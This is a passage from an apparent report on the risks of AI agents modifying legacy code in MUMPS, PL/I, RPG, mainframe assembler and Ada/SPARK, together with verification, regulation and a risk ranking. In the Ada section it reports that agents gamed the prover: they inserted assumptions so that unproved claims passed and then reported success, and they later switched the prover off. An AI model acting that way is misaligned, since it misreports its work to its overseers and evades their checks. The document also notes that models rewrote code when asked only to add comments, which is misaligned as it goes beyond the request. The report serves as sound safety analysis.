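When MUMPS converts text to a number, it stops at the comma, so a dose of "1,000" mg counts as 1 mg. MUMPS also evaluates arithmetic from left to right, so `10+5*3` equals 45. If an agent copies that expression into Java unchanged, the result becomes 25, and neither language gives a warning.

Existing MUMPS code is also hard to read. The module that Diggs and colleagues studied has about one comment for every 22 lines, and MUMPS programmers often put five or six statements on a line. When the researchers first asked models to add comments, the models often also rewrote the code, splitting one line into several. Hospitals that use AI only to explain their code may therefore get changes they didn't request.

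Evidence on how well models write MUMPS is anecdotal. In *AI getting better at MUMPS and VistA*, an April 2025 post on a forum for VistA programmers, Kreis (2025) reported that two new models could write a routine in the system's house style and that the code ran. When Kreis asked, a model also replaced the standard library calls with direct references to positions in the stored record. This change needs a careful check because the library call normally returns a field as users see it, while a direct reference returns the stored code. The program could still run but print "M" where it used to print "MALE".

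Hospitals have good ways to check an agent's code. Free versions of MUMPS run on ordinary computers, so an agent can run both the old and new code, and the old system can serve as the oracle if the hospital can provide suitable test records. Pharmacists and nurses also notice some wrong doses before they reach a patient. But these checks work best on errors that look odd, and a missing allergy warning looks the same as the correct output for a patient with no allergies.

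### PL/I, RPG and mainframe assembler

PL/I, RPG and mainframe assembler have little public code and almost no measurements of how agents handle them.

The PL/I code in a source file may differ from the code that runs, because PL/I macro procedures run during compilation and write more PL/I. According to *Translating PL/I Macro Procedures into Java Using Automatic Templatization* (2025), Java has no similar mechanism. If a tool knows which text values a program passes to a macro, it can expand the macro into ordinary PL/I for a model to translate, but one shared macro may then become dozens of separate pieces of Java. The paper's method instead uses symbolic execution to turn each macro into a template with placeholders, which a model then translates. An agent that reads a macro as ordinary code can misunderstand every program that uses it.

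A study that seems to cover PL/I may not have tested it. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* includes the language in its title, but its abstract describes the 3.4 million lines in the test as COBOL. The reported 93% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on PL/I.

Older RPG programs run inside a built-in cycle that reads a record, performs the calculations, writes the output and repeats until the file ends. This loop does not appear in the source code, so a model that translates only the visible statements would produce a program that processes one record and stops. That error is easy to notice, but a subtotal printed at the wrong point would be much harder to spot. RPG programs normally need one of IBM's business computers, so an agent without access to one has to work from reading the code alone.

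Mainframe assembler probably has the weakest checks of the three. The code works on bytes and registers without declared types, so the assembler will usually accept an instruction for binary numbers applied to a packed decimal field. Reviewers are little help, since mainframe experts barely agreed with one another about comments on such code. They disagreed even though the public Walmart program in the study is unusually well commented, with about one comment for every two lines.

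The stakes are high too. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes GAO's description of a system in assembly language and COBOL that holds taxpayer data. Many other IRS processes depend directly or indirectly on the system's output, so an error could spread into notices, refunds and penalties before anyone traced it.

No public benchmark seems to test agents on maintaining existing code in MUMPS, PL/I, RPG, mainframe assembler or Ada. Legacy-Bench, by Tchourakov and colleagues, includes assembly, but only for the x86 processors used in personal computers.

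### Ada and the SPARK prover

Rarity alone does not make an agent's errors hard to catch. Ada has little public code and few programmers, but its designers wanted compilers to find mistakes early, and it lets programmers state limits that go unstated in COBOL.

Suppose a payroll deduction can never exceed $200. A programmer can make that limit part of the type:

```ada
type Deduction is delta 0.01 digits 5 range 0.00 .. 200.00;
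```

In Legacy-Bench, an agent's COBOL calculated $275.00 instead of $125.00. If the program makes that mistake, it stops with an error instead of printing a plausible payslip, but a wrong deduction of $150.00 would still pass.

SPARK, a subset of Ada, goes further because its code can be checked with a tool called GNATprove. The tool turns the code and its stated conditions into mathematical claims, known as proof obligations, and tries to prove them for every possible input. At a basic level, it can prove that a program never divides by zero or lets a value go outside its allowed range. If the programmer also writes down what the program should calculate, GNATprove can prove that the code calculates it.

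Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents based on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 write security software this way, including encryption methods and secure network connections. When a proof failed, GNATprove reported which claim it could not establish, often with an input that broke it, and the agent tried again. The finished collection had 77,700 lines, nearly all written by agents, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption method, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. This is a single comparison, and Philipp works for the security company secunet, but the code and proofs are public.

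Progress has been quick. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* describes a 2025 tool by Cramer and McIntyre that only added annotations to existing programs. The tool completed all the proofs for 50.7% of those programs.

The proofs did not catch every error. In one encryption method, an agent wrote a function that packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Every proof passed, and so did the tests against official values for the smallest version, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the error. In another program, the agent swapped two fields when computing a secret key. Every proof passed again, because nobody had stated the correct order of the fields as something to prove. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the other side was running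 OpenSSH, an independent program.

The agents also tried to get around the prover. When one could not complete some proofs, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove assume a claim is true, and then reported success. Human review caught the assumed claims. After Philipp banned the command in the agent's instructions, an agent switched the prover off for many sections of code instead. An automatic ban on switching off the prover would not work, because some code, such as code for network connections, legitimately lies outside SPARK.

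In the risk model's terms, Philipp's checks worked well together because they had different sources of truth. The prover relied on logic, the test values came from standards bodies, and other programmers wrote OpenSSH. An agent that misread a standard could repeat the mistake in its code and its own tests, but not in OpenSSH.

These results don't apply directly to old aircraft software. The agents wrote new code designed for proof, while much existing Ada uses features outside SPARK and lacks the necessary annotations. For most of Philipp's collection, GNATprove proved only that the code was free of run-time errors, which would not catch a missing rounding rule. Still, the example shows that a rare language need not be weakly checked. The amount of public code in a language affects how often an agent makes errors, while the compiler, the prover and the available oracles determine how many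 of those errors remain.

### Rules that apply whoever wrote the code

Some industries, most strictly aviation, require checks that an organization can't drop just because an agent seems reliable. Longhurst's *Explaining DO-178C* (2026) calls DO-178C the primary standard that US and European aviation authorities use for aircraft software. The standard sets objectives for each stage of the work, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows a developer has met them (EASA, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*), so an agent's own report of success would not satisfy it.

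Aviation's testing requirements grow with the consequences of a failure. For software whose failure could cause a crash, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a rule such as "deploy if A and B", testers need one case where both are true, one where only A is true, and one where only B is true. If an agent wrote "or" by mistake, the last two cases would give the wrong result. This requirement targets a weakness seen in American Express's COBOL migration, where the tests caught only 29% of such swaps in the code they reached.

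Industrial plants have similar standards for safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries. Both require more rigorous development and testing the more a safety function must reduce risk. But they don't cover every controller. An ordinary conveyor program may fall outside them, in which case the plant owner decides how thoroughly to test it.

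Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks in the European Union to record, test, assess and approve changes to their systems before making them. A supplementary regulation requires the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request and carry them out. These rules would have made TSB's undocumented decision to skip a test harder to defend. But they set no minimum number of planted errors that a test must catch, so a bank could comply with tests that miss rounding errors, as American Express's did.

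DORA also requires most financial firms to assess the risks of legacy systems at least once a year. It defines legacy systems narrowly, as those at the end of their life that can't be upgraded or that their supplier no longer supports. A 50-year-old COBOL program on a current IBM mainframe might not meet that definition.

United States law excludes most hospital record software from regulation as a medical device, so a hospital that lets an agent change its MUMPS code may have to decide for itself which checks are enough.

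In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Where AI changes a controller's program, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They advise testing first on separate equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

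The guidance is sensible but voluntary, and it mainly covers AI that runs in a plant rather than AI that writes code for it. An agent that drafts a program for engineers to test is less dangerous than one that can alter a running controller, though both may produce the same faulty program. CISA and ASD's ACSC also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business systems.

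### Ranking the settings

The table compares the conditions that determine how easily an organization can catch and correct an agent's errors. The column on experts is the least certain because nobody seems to have published a reliable count of experts in any of these languages.

| Language | Public code | Compiler | Oracle | Experts | Can a fault be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller languages | Little, from few sources | Free for Structured Text, but makers' versions differ | Old program with a plant or simulator | Many, often tied to one maker's equipment | Often not, if machinery or people are hurt |
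| MUMPS | Much, mostly VistA | Free | Old system with test records | Few | Records yes, treatment no |
| PL/I | Little | Mainly IBM's | Old program on a mainframe | Few | Usually |
| RPG | Little | IBM's, on its own computers | Old program on the same computers | Few | Usually |
| Mainframe assembler | Very little | IBM's, with free emulators for simple programs | Old program on a mainframe | Very few | Usually, but slowly |
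| Ada | Little | Free, with a prover for SPARK | Written requirements, test rigs and proofs | Few | Not in flight |

The settings below are in order of the likely harm from one change by an agent, highest first. "Measured" means that a study has tested something close to the setting, even if only in a benchmark or a single project.

| Setting | Error rate | Errors missed | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
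| 1. Controllers for machines that share equipment | Measured in simulation | Measured for simple checks | Inferred |
| 2. MUMPS that affects treatment | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| 3. Mainframe assembler in tax and payment systems | Inferred | Partly measured, from experts' disagreement | Inferred |
| 4. COBOL online transactions | Measured for COBOL in general | Inferred | Inferred |
| 5. PL/I and RPG business systems | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
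| 6. COBOL batch jobs whose old version still runs | Measured | Measured in one migration | Inferred |
| 7. Fortran simulations whose old version still runs | Measured on few tasks | Inferred | Inferred |
| 8. Ada with SPARK proofs and aviation testing | Inferred | Partly measured, on new code | Inferred |

Controllers rank first because models fail most of the hard tasks, simple checks miss many of the failures, and errors can cause physical damage. A plant ranks several places lower if it has a separate, certified safety system that agents can't change. Without one, an agent's program may be the only thing preventing two machines from colliding.

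MUMPS ranks second more because of the harm an error could do than because its checks are weak. A hospital can run old and new code side by side fairly cheaply, and if it does so thoroughly, it might be safer than a tax agency with an assembly program that nobody fully understands. But harm to a patient is harder to reverse than a mistaken tax charge, which the agency can usually refund.

COBOL appears twice because its online transactions and batch jobs can have very different checks. Online transactions rank higher because their timing faults are hard to reproduce and customers see the results immediately. A batch job whose old version no longer runs has lost the oracle for checking new output, so it should rank near assembler. COBOL would rise in a ranking by total harm, because the formula multiplies by the number of changes, *N*, and agents will probably make far more changes to COBOL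 than to MUMPS or assembler.

Ada's place at the bottom of the ranking is the most debatable, because a fault in flight software could kill hundreds of people. If such a fault does 10,000 times as much harm as a billing error, the checks must miss one ten-thousandth as many errors for the risk to be equal. Proof, strict testing and certification together may achieve this, but nobody has measured whether they do for agent-written code. Old Ada code without proofs, in a system outside aviation's rules, could rank as high as third.

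MUMPS would be the easiest of the unmeasured entries to test. Researchers already have VistA, a large public system with a searchable archive of documents, as well as free compilers. They could plant faults in VistA's pharmacy code and count how many an agent, a test suite and a pharmacist each catch.
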